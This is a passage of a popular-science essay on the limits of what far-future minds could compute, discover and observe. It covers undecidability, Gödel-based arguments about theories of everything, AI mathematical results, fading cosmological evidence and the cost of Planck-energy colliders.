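A well-known trick makes the case of 400 fields much easier than this. The computer can split the fields into two groups of 200, list the 2^200 (about 10^60) possible totals for each group, and look for a pair that adds up to the target. A civilisation with 10^120 operations could easily do this. For a model with 10^500 vacua, the lists would still need about 10^250 entries, so the trick only delays the point at which the search becomes impossible.

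NP-completeness also describes only the worst cases, and the real theory might be one of the easier ones. But the search might instead be harder. Halverson and Ruehle (2018), in *Computational complexity of vacua and near-vacua in field and string theory*, found that a computer must also verify that a candidate vacuum is stable, which means solving one kind of hard problem inside another. Finding near-vacua, which only nearly qualify, is much quicker.

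Denef and Douglas think that we might one day have compelling evidence that some string theory vacuum describes our universe and still never identify it. They do not conclude that string theory is untestable. Physicists test theories of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, even though finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a large one is also NP-hard.

They also ask how the universe reached a suitable vacuum within seconds of the Big Bang if finding one is so hard. *Understanding the landscape* describes one answer, which is that a multiverse produced many vacua and we live in a suitable one. *Fast optimization algorithms and the cosmological constant* (2017) points out that, in the model with two settings for each field, an observer could find a right combination without searching. Our universe already has one, so measuring each field's setting would reveal it. Those measurements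 would be difficult, though, because the energies needed to disturb such fields may be far beyond any accelerator.

A complete list of vacua would not be enough to identify ours either. Suppose there are 10^500, with properties spread evenly. About one in 10^120 would have a cosmological constant as small as ours, and about one in 4 × 10^171 of those would also match the 19 constants to nine digits. That leaves more than 10^200 vacua that match everything measured so far but differ in ways nobody has measured yet, so only new observations could narrow them down.

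### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Rees writes in the Prospect essay that any process is in principle computable. Even if he is right, a computer that can imitate every step of a process may be unable to answer some questions about it. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually halt or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build a second program that takes any program as input, checks whether that program would halt when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, the second program would halt exactly when it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

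Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, found the same obstacle in the physics of materials. The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest energy level and the next one up. It determines much of the material's behavior near absolute zero. Exciting a gapped material from its lowest level takes a minimum amount of energy, while a gapless material can be excited by any amount, however small.

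The three researchers considered an infinite square grid of particles, each affected only by its nearest neighbours under a rule that is the same everywhere. For every whole number n, they wrote down a rule under which the lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer running on the input n. The rule also arranges the particles in squares of ever larger sizes, each holding a copy of the computation whose time and memory are limited by the square's size. If the computer eventually halts, every large enough square adds a little energy. Across the infinite grid, the added energy grows without limit, so a simple state with no computation in it becomes the lowest-energy state, with a gap of at least 1 between its energy and the next lowest. If the computer never halts, there is no gap. A method that could always tell whether a material has a gap would therefore solve Turing's halting problem,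 so no such method exists.

They also proved that for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, there are particular materials of this kind for which the existence of a gap cannot be proved or disproved from those axioms.

Later work removed some of the restrictions. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result from grids to chains of particles, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extended it to rules that treat all directions of the grid alike. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) presents an algorithm for infinite chains that calculates upper limits on the gap. These limits get closer and closer to the true value, but no general method can calculate how close they are. If the gap is zero, the limits will eventually fall below any chosen value.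 If they stay at 5 for a billion years, the gap may be 5, or the limits may still fall.

A large enough computer could still calculate the energy levels of any real piece of metal directly, because the metal has a finite number of atoms. Cubitt and colleagues describe the materials in their proof as highly artificial, and each particle needs an enormous number of possible states. The team also cannot point to a specific material whose gap is undecidable. But the proof does show that extrapolation can mislead physicists in practice. They usually simulate larger and larger samples and assume that the trend will continue, but some of these materials look gapless up to a certain size and then suddenly develop a gap. No algorithm can calculate that size in general, so even a civilisation that had simulated a sample as large as a galaxy could be wrong about a slightly larger one.

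### Must a theory of everything be incomplete?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much larger conclusion from such results in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They claim that no algorithmic theory of everything can be complete, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

Faizal and colleagues treat the final theory of physics as a list of axioms plus mechanical rules for deriving theorems. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers. Faizal and colleagues say that the unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of black holes. To capture those facts, they add what they call non-algorithmic understanding, a set of truths that no program could generate. Because every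 simulation runs on an algorithm, they conclude that none could include those truths.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from arithmetic to black holes. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some statement is unprovable, but that statement need not describe anything an experimenter could measure, and Faizal and colleagues do not identify a measurable fact that a particular theory cannot derive. They also overstate a related theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. He showed that a system cannot prove of any particular string that its shortest description exceeds a certain length. They write that a system cannot decide any sentence whose own shortest description exceeds that length, but it is easy to prove in arithmetic that a number equals itself, even when the number has a billion random digits and no short description.

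Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that Faizal and colleagues confuse what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Any laptop can calculate the next step, even though no algorithm can tell for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. To show that nobody could simulate our universe, Faizal and colleagues would need to find a physical process whose next step depends on solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has found one. A commenter on *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) made the same objection. Another, in the forum thread *The Universe is No Simulation*, wrote that nothing in the argument depends on quantum gravity, so it would apply equally well to theories unrelated to physics, such as a theory of packing a lunchbox.

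Redden's objection seems to refute the claim about simulation. It does not rule out a weaker claim, that no single algorithm will answer every question about what the laws imply. But even then, a theory could state all the laws correctly, just as the rules of the Game of Life are complete although no general method can answer some questions about its patterns.

Faizal and colleagues also rely on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no formal system can prove. If so, humans might understand something that digital machines never could, and Rees would be wrong about who will understand the world best. Critics usually reply that we can recognise Gödel's unprovable statement as true only if we already know that the system is consistent, and people are sometimes wrong about that. The logician Gottlob Frege,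 for example, spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction.

General relativity is incomplete in a way that is easier to interpret. Penrose proved in 1965 that if gravity is strong enough to trap light and certain other conditions hold, the theory describes at least one light ray whose path stops after a finite distance. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, argues that the theorem is about models of spacetime and shows only that they fail to describe everything, although many writers treat the stopping place, a singularity, as a physical object. Physicists can hope to repair such a failure with a better theory, but Gödel's incompleteness would return however many axioms they added, as long as a program could list them.

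A civilisation might also have the final theory without knowing it. Kiefer (2023) concludes in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* that unless space and time consist of discrete units, nobody can decide whether a given theory is the final one.

### A mind inside the universe it studies

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007; journal version 2008), Wolpert derived limits on knowledge from the fact that any observer is part of the universe it is trying to understand. He defined "inference device" broadly enough to include anything that observes the present, predicts the future or remembers the past.

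An argument like Turing's shows that a machine cannot correctly answer every yes-or-no question about itself. If it is asked "Will your answer to this question be no?", either answer will be wrong. A faster processor or a better theory would not help.

Wolpert proved the other limit, which is that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. This is his name for the most capable kind of device, roughly the physical counterpart of a computer that can imitate any other. A simplified version of the argument uses two machines, A and B, that are each supposed to be able to predict the other's answer to any question. Someone asks A whether B is about to say yes, and at the same moment asks B whether A is about to say no. If A says yes and is right, then B says yes, which is wrong because A didn't say no. If A says no and is right, then B says no, which is wrong because A did say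 no. So at least one of the machines must be wrong.

Under these limits, a machine that cannot predict its own answer may still know every law of physics and predict the orbit of every planet. The limit on rivals matters most if several machine civilisations share the future, because at most one of them could be a strong inference device, however much computing power they had.

### Are the laws themselves exact?

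In *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound*, Paul Davies compares the laws of nature to software and the universe to the hardware that runs it, whereas physicists usually treat the laws as exact mathematics that exists independently of the universe. If the observable universe can hold only about 10^122 bits, he argues, it cannot run laws that require infinitely many decimal places, so the laws must be slightly imprecise. The idea goes back to Rolf Landauer, who wrote that a sensible theory of physics "should not invoke calculative routines that in fact cannot be carried out."

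The imprecision would usually be far too small to notice. Experimenters have tested the conservation of electric charge to about one part in 10^12, so they would not detect an error in the 122nd decimal place. Quantum mechanics is a better place to look, because describing n entangled particles, which share a single quantum state, can take 2^n numbers. With about 400 particles, that is more numbers than the universe has bits. Davies thinks a quantum computer with 500 entangled particles might therefore suffer errors that no method could correct.

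He makes an exception for quantum states that have a short description however many particles they contain, just as a short program can produce endless digits of π. In 2015 physicists entangled almost 3,000 atoms using a single particle of light, but the state they made was one of these simple ones, so the result is not evidence against his view. A test would need hundreds of particles in a state with no short description, and enough control to distinguish a new kind of error from ordinary noise.

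Davies offers the energy of empty space as possible evidence. The simplest quantum calculation gives a value about 10^122 times too large, but if he cuts the calculation off at the limit of 10^122 bits, he gets roughly the observed value. This agreement is partly circular, because one way of deriving the limit uses the size of the event horizon, which depends on the energy of empty space. In his version, that energy also changes as the limit grows. He acknowledges that this conflicts with the conservation of energy unless something else, such as the strength of gravity, changes to compensate.

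The standard objection is that a falling stone does not calculate its path. Information is usually seen as something observers use to describe the world, so a limit on how much they can write down does not limit how exactly the stone obeys the law. Davies states this view fairly and agrees that his proposal depends on rejecting it. He also notes that physicists derived the limit from quantum field theory, one of the theories it is supposed to restrict.

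*Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* applies a similar limit to complex systems. If predicting a system would require processing more than about 10^120 bits, it could obey additional laws without contradicting the laws that govern its atoms. In living things, even a protein chain of 93 units has more than 10^120 possible sequences. But the same objection applies, because atoms may obey the ordinary laws exactly even when nobody can calculate the result.

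### What AI had discovered by late 2026

AI systems have been most successful at discovery in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program FunSearch looked for the largest set of points, in a grid with three positions along each of eight dimensions, such that no three lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. It found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Anyone can verify this by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of points in the set, finding the third point on their line, and confirming that it is not in the set.

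Many newer claims are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs may contain errors. Those results remain company claims until other mathematicians have studied them.

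High test scores are weaker evidence of discovery. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the 43 problems in the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, but the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

The model behind the manuscripts also produced the result that OpenAI claimed in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Even if the result is correct, it would be a consequence of equations that physicists have used since the nineteenth century, not a new law of nature.

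AI has rediscovered a known law of nature from observations. In 2022 the astrophysicist Pablo Lemos and his colleagues trained a neural network on thirty years of positions of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. A second program then searched for a simple formula that reproduced what the network had learned, and found Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers had built in two of Newton's laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. Without the recorded orbits, the program could have produced both an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law, but it could not have determined which one describes the planets' motion.

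## What could far-future minds still observe and test?

The program that rediscovered Newton's law of gravitation in 2022 needed thirty years of recorded orbits. Far-future minds will also need data to choose between theories that are equally consistent. Some evidence that telescopes can collect today will disappear within about a trillion years, but new kinds of evidence will also appear.

### How evidence of the Big Bang fades

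Krauss and Scherrer argue in *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007) that astronomers living when the smallest stars are dying will be unable to discover that the universe is expanding or that it began in a hot Big Bang. Today's astronomers know this mainly because distant galaxies are receding, the microwave background fills the sky, and ancient gas contains the mixture of light elements a hot Big Bang would have produced.

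Every galaxy outside the Local Group will cross the event horizon within roughly 100 billion years. Nobody will see it cross, because light it emitted earlier will keep arriving, ever redder and fainter. Distances will double every 12 billion years, and each doubling will make the galaxy sixteen times fainter, because each photon will arrive with half the energy, photons will arrive half as often, and they will spread over four times the area. Krauss and Scherrer expect all these galaxies to be invisible within the trillions of years that the smallest stars live. The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged long before then, so astronomers will see a single galaxy surrounded by empty space.

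The microwave background is brightest at a wavelength of about a millimetre. A little over 100 billion years from now, when space has stretched a thousandfold, that wavelength will be a metre. Each photon will have a thousandth of its present energy, and the same photons will fill a billion times the volume, so the radiation will be 10^12 times weaker. Later, the galaxy will block it, because free electrons between the stars reflect radio waves longer than about 300 kilometres. The wavelength doubles every 12 billion years, so it will reach that length in roughly 330 billion years. A telescope outside the galaxy could still receive the radiation, but after about a trillion years its waves will be longer than the distance to the event horizon, and no instrument will detect them.

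The chemical evidence of the Big Bang will fade too. The Big Bang turned about a quarter of ordinary matter into helium and left a trace of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Stars have added only a little helium since, but they may eventually raise its share to 60 percent. They also destroy deuterium. Astronomers now measure the original amount of deuterium in distant gas clouds lit from behind by bright galaxies called quasars, but both the clouds and the quasars will have gone from view.

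Without those observations, future astronomers could not infer from general relativity that the universe is expanding. The theory implies that the universe expands or contracts only if matter fills space fairly evenly, and they would have no reason to assume that. A lone galaxy in static, empty space is also consistent with the theory, at least until the galaxy collapses. Krauss and Scherrer therefore think that future astronomers would believe in an "island universe", as many people did around 1900. Those future astronomers could estimate the galaxy's age from its oldest stars, but they could not work out how it began.

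Astronomers living when the universe was a tenth of its present age could not have detected dark energy, because it was then too small a part of the universe's total energy. We happen to live when both dark energy and the Big Bang leave visible traces, but other important evidence may have disappeared before astronomers existed.

### Records and runaway stars

Krauss and Scherrer's argument is strongest for newcomers, such as a species that evolves around a small star two trillion years from now. A civilisation that had lasted since our time could look up what its ancestors saw. Loeb notes in *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars* (2011) that future astronomers may already have cosmology texts. Those texts could outlast the stars if the civilisation kept enough copies and compared them regularly.

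Records can answer only questions about things that somebody measured. For example, recent measurements hint that dark energy is changing. If nobody improved on those measurements before the other galaxies faded from view, later astronomers could not settle the question by observing more galaxies. Later minds would also have to trust that nobody had altered the records.

Loeb therefore looked for evidence that future astronomers could collect themselves. The giant black hole at the centre of the Milky Way occasionally flings out a star at about 1,000 kilometres per second, which is fast enough to escape the galaxy. This happens once every 10,000 to 1,000,000 years and should continue far into the future. The acceleration of such a star at a distance r is

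d²r/dt² = −GM/r² + H²r,

where M is the galaxy's mass within that distance and H is the final rate of cosmic expansion. The first term is the galaxy's pull, and the second is the push of dark energy. If the merged galaxy has a mass of ten trillion Suns, the push becomes stronger than the pull about 7.5 million light years away. A star gets there in some 2 billion years. Much farther out, the escaping stars recede at speeds proportional to their distances, just as galaxies do today.

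These measurements are much easier over longer periods. Loeb calculates that the acceleration today would be at most about 10^-10 centimetres per second squared, so a star's speed would change by at most about 0.03 centimetres per second in ten years. He expected the best instruments to detect changes of about one centimetre per second. Over a million years, the change could reach 30 metres per second, which astronomers can already measure in bright stars.

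Loeb then works backwards from dark energy to the Big Bang. According to the standard theory, a galaxy settles at a density up to about 200 times the average density around it at the time it forms. Astronomers could measure the merged galaxy's density, divide by 200, and find that matter was about twice as dense as dark energy when the galaxy formed. Matter thins out as space expands but dark energy does not, so matter must have dominated earlier. Astronomers could then use the light elements in very old stars to work out how hot the early universe was, although the smallest stars slowly mix in helium they make themselves.

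This reasoning assumes that the galaxy formed in an expanding universe with matter spread almost evenly. Krauss and Scherrer say nobody would suspect this, so the reasoning would work better for checking an inherited theory than for discovering one. But the motion of the stars would be enough to show that empty space pushes things apart, so Krauss and Scherrer were wrong to say that dark energy would be undetectable. Loeb mentions an earlier proposal to use rockets instead of stars, which a machine civilisation could do even after the last stars had burned out.

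### Only one sky to sample

Runaway stars could not replace the detailed map of the early universe that astronomers can make today. Slight ripples in the density of matter, probably left by quantum fluctuations in the first instant, later grew into galaxies. Theories of that instant predict the average strength of the ripples at each size, but not the location of each one. To test such a theory, astronomers have to average over many ripples, and they can observe only one universe.

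If they can measure N independent ripples of a given size, the smallest possible error in the average strength is

ΔP/P = 1/√N.

Estimating the average strength of ripples from a hundred of them gives an error of 10 percent, and using a million gives 0.1 percent. Only a few of the largest ripples fit inside the visible universe, so their average strength will remain uncertain however good telescopes become. Cosmologists call this limit cosmic variance.

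In *The Optimal Cosmic Epoch for Precision Cosmology*, Loeb (2012) calculated when the universe contained the most usable ripples within one region of the size that light and expansion set at the time. He counted

N = V(k_max³ − k_min³)/(12π²),

where V is the region's volume, on a scale that removes the effect of expansion. The value of k is largest for the shortest usable ripples and smallest for the longest, so the short ones make up nearly all of the total. Early on, the region was small. Later, gravity pulled the short ripples together into galaxies and erased their original pattern. The best time was a few hundred million years after the Big Bang, when distances were about an eleventh of what they are now.

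Light from that time is still arriving, so nobody had to be alive then to benefit, and astronomers today can see many such regions at once. According to *Is the Cosmological Coincidence a Problem?* (2012), the number of visible ripples peaks at about the present. Waiting another 12 billion years would reveal about 60 percent more of the universe, but the light from every source would be stretched to twice its present wavelength. Telescopes sent to other galaxies could sample the same region in more detail, but they could not enlarge the region astronomers at home can learn about, because no message can reach home sooner than light travelling directly would have.

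The most promising signal comes from hydrogen, which gives off radio waves 21 centimetres long. Waves from the best epoch have stretched to about 2.3 metres by the time they reach Earth. *From Cosmology to Cosmonomy* (2025) lists observing them among the methods that could extend precise cosmology to much earlier times. Hydrogen could reveal ripples throughout a volume, while the microwave background, which has provided much of the best data so far, comes from a thin shell around us.

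Loeb estimates that a perfect hydrogen survey could test some predictions about the ripples to one part in 10^9. By the square-root rule, that requires about 10^18 independent samples. If each took thirty bits, the survey would produce 3 × 10^19 bits of data, which would weigh about a thirtieth of a gram if stored as densely as in DNA. Collecting the data is much harder than storing it, because other radio sources drown out the signal and instruments are not sensitive enough. A long-lived civilisation could work on both problems for perhaps 200 billion years, until these waves too become longer than 300 kilometres and can no longer enter the galaxy. Loeb finds that information would eventually be lost under any accelerating expansion, even if dark energy changes.

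### A collider for quantum gravity

Physicists do not have to rely on what the sky provides, because they can also create extreme conditions. The hardest conditions to create are those in which gravity and quantum mechanics matter equally. This happens at the Planck energy,

E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.22 × 10^28 electronvolts.

Gravity between particles strengthens with the square of their energy and becomes comparable to the other forces only at the Planck energy. That is 2 billion joules per particle, about as much as burning a car's tank of petrol releases. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva collides protons with a combined energy of 1.36 × 10^13 electronvolts, about 900 trillion times less than the Planck energy. Gravity between particles at the LHC's energy is still some 10^30 times weaker than at the Planck energy.

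If the LHC's magnets grew no stronger, a ring that reached the Planck energy would have a radius of about 400 light years. Even that would not work, because charged particles lose energy as light whenever their path bends. Casher and Nussinov, in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* (1997), calculate that a ring as large as the visible universe would fall far short. (They invert one factor in the formula, but correcting it still leaves protons with only about a fifty-thousandth of the Planck energy.)

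The two physicists, who had begun this work in *Some Speculations on the Ultimate Planck Energy*, looked for a design that would succeed:

- **A straight accelerator.** The strongest electric field that ordinary materials can withstand would need about 100 light years to do the job. The pipe would have a mass of 20,000 Suns, and the particle could not stray from its path by more than a tenth of an atom's width. Nobody could correct its course on the way, because a warning sent ahead at the speed of light would arrive almost at the same moment as the particle.
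- **A slingshot around black holes.** The physicist William Unruh proposed sending a neutral particle back and forth between moving black holes, so that it gained energy on each pass. It would need about 54 passes, and any error in its aim would grow at least tenfold each time. The first aim would have to be accurate to one part in 10^50, which quantum uncertainty forbids.
- **A beam of light that pushes a charged particle.** The particle soon moves so fast that the light hardly catches up with it. Waiting for a larger universe would not help much either, because expansion weakens the beam.

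A more general limit applies to any field that fills a roughly round region. A field of strength F across a region of size R can give a particle of charge q an energy of at most qFR. The field itself also has energy, and if FR becomes too large, the machine collapses into a black hole. The limit on FR does not depend on the machine's size. Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, puts the maximum particle energy at about 10^27 electronvolts, a twelfth of the Planck energy.

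Casher and Nussinov suspect that nature forbids particles from reaching the Planck energy, but they admit finding no single principle behind all the failures. One of their arguments is also wrong. They reject putting an accelerator on a fast rocket because they calculate that taking 100 kilograms to 99.5 percent of the speed of light would require fuel with the mass of 10^17 Suns, even with an exhaust of pure light. The standard rocket equation gives a starting mass of about two tonnes.

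Lacki objects that matter already moves that fast in nature. Explosions called gamma-ray bursts throw out gas at more than 99.99 percent of the speed of light, and an oncoming particle would have at least 200 times its usual energy to anyone moving with that gas. He concludes that a Planck collider is extremely difficult but probably not impossible. A long, thin machine might also avoid collapse. The strongest electric field that empty space can support would allow an accelerator about 9 million kilometres long, but no solid material could survive in such a field.

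### The power bill

Even at the Planck energy, particles would almost never come close enough together to reveal anything new. Lacki estimates the target area for a Planck-scale event at 3.3 × 10^-65 square centimetres. Two protons at that energy have a target area of more than 10^-24 square centimetres for ordinary collisions, so only about one collision in 10^41 would be of interest, and the energy put into the rest would be wasted.

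The table gives Lacki's minimum figures for a single Planck-scale event.

| Colliding particles | Energy needed (joules) | Mass equivalent | Power if the run lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protons | 10^49 | 70 Suns | 1 billion Suns |
| Electrons | 9 × 10^48 | 50 Suns | 700 million Suns |
| Photons | 10^44 | 230 Earths | 10,000 Suns |
| Neutrinos | 4 × 10^38 | About a tenth of the Moon | 3 percent of the Sun |

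Neutrinos waste the least energy because they rarely interact, but they have no electric charge, so electric fields cannot accelerate them. A civilisation would have to accelerate other particles and let them decay into neutrinos. The proton figure is also optimistic, because the collisions are between quarks, and each quark usually carries only a small part of its proton's energy. A useful experiment might need thousands of events, and so thousands of times the energy needed for one.

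### Would black holes hide the result?

A collision near the Planck energy might form a black hole. A particle with energy E can probe distances down to roughly ħc/E, so higher energies reveal shorter distances. But the same energy forms a black hole if it is squeezed within a radius of 2GE/c⁴. The two lengths become similar near the Planck energy, at about 10^-35 metres. Above that, a collision with 100 times the energy would make a black hole about 100 times as wide. Experimenters could not see inside it, so a more powerful machine would hide a larger region instead of revealing shorter distances.

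This would prevent them from exploring distances much shorter than 10^-35 metres, if such distances mean anything at all. A collider at the Planck energy would still be useful. A black hole that small should vanish almost at once in a burst of a few particles, and physicists could compare their number, type and energy with the predictions of rival theories. Nobody can say in advance how clear the answer would be, because that depends on the theory of quantum gravity the experiment is supposed to test.

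### Evidence without a collider

The early universe may have left particles or defects in space, such as extremely thin "cosmic strings", that occasionally release particles close to the Planck energy. The most energetic cosmic rays that Casher and Nussinov cite have about 3 × 10^20 electronvolts, but neutrinos with far more energy could cross the universe undetected. A neutrino of 10^26 electronvolts that struck the sea would release about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Lacki imagines covering the oceans with underwater microphones to listen for such impacts, or using satellites to watch a million icy bodies beyond Neptune for radio flashes. The same detectors could find other civilisations' colliders, and existing searches suggest that no powerful one is running in our galaxy.

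Rare events in ordinary matter could also reveal Planck-scale physics. Some physicists conjecture that tiny black holes briefly appear and vanish everywhere, breaking rules that the other forces obey. If they can make protons decay, a rough estimate of the average proton lifetime is

(E_P/m_pc²)⁴ × ħ/(m_pc²) ≈ 10^45 years,

where m_p is the proton's mass. To expect one decay a year, a civilisation would have to watch 10^45 protons, about as many as there are in an asteroid 110 kilometres across. That is far less matter than a proton collider would use up. Neutrinos from stars and cosmic rays would cause many more false alarms than real decays, and no shield can stop them, so the experiment might work best after the stars had died. It might also find nothing. Casher and Nussinov suggest that a final theory could exclude energies above the Planck energy altogether, in which case they would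 leave no traces.

Black holes will eventually provide natural Planck-scale experiments. A black hole gets hotter as it shrinks, and the last few particles it emits should have nearly the Planck energy. A black hole with the mass of the Sun will reach this stage in about 2 × 10^67 years, and heavier ones will take longer. Anyone who still had working instruments could then observe this final stage, which nobody has ever seen. Ćirković quotes a reviewer who pointed out that we can test theories about the future only by waiting, and asked who would be there to test them.

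### Should a civilisation observe or calculate?

Energy that a civilisation uses in an accelerator is no longer available for computing. The 10^49 joules needed for one proton event would be enough to erase about 4 × 10^101 bits at the horizon temperature, which is more than 10^16 times Bostrom's estimate for all the computing that starlight could power. But the energy that Krauss and Starkman's civilisation collects would be enough for more than 10^18 such events. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could therefore produce a few thousand of them with a negligible share of its energy, although a civilisation with one star could not.

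Whether experiments are worth the fuel depends on what the computing is for. If a civilisation wants to run as many minds as possible, spending half its fuel on experiments halves the number of minds. If it is searching blindly for the laws of nature, spending that half shortens the longest theory it can test by only one bit. Measuring a single constant to nine digits provides about thirty bits, so a civilisation searching for new laws should make such a measurement even if doing so uses most of its fuel.

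Timing matters more for telescopes than for colliders. If the laws of nature stay the same, a collider will produce the same results in a trillion years as it would today, provided its builders still have the fuel. But nobody can postpone a survey of the early universe for that long. A civilisation that slept for 1.2 trillion years would wake when erasing bits took the least energy, but by then the microwave background would be undetectable. To survey it in time, the civilisation could devote the Sun's entire output to telescopes for a million years before going to sleep. That would take about 10^40 joules, less than one part in 10^27 of the energy that Krauss and Starkman's civilisation could collect.
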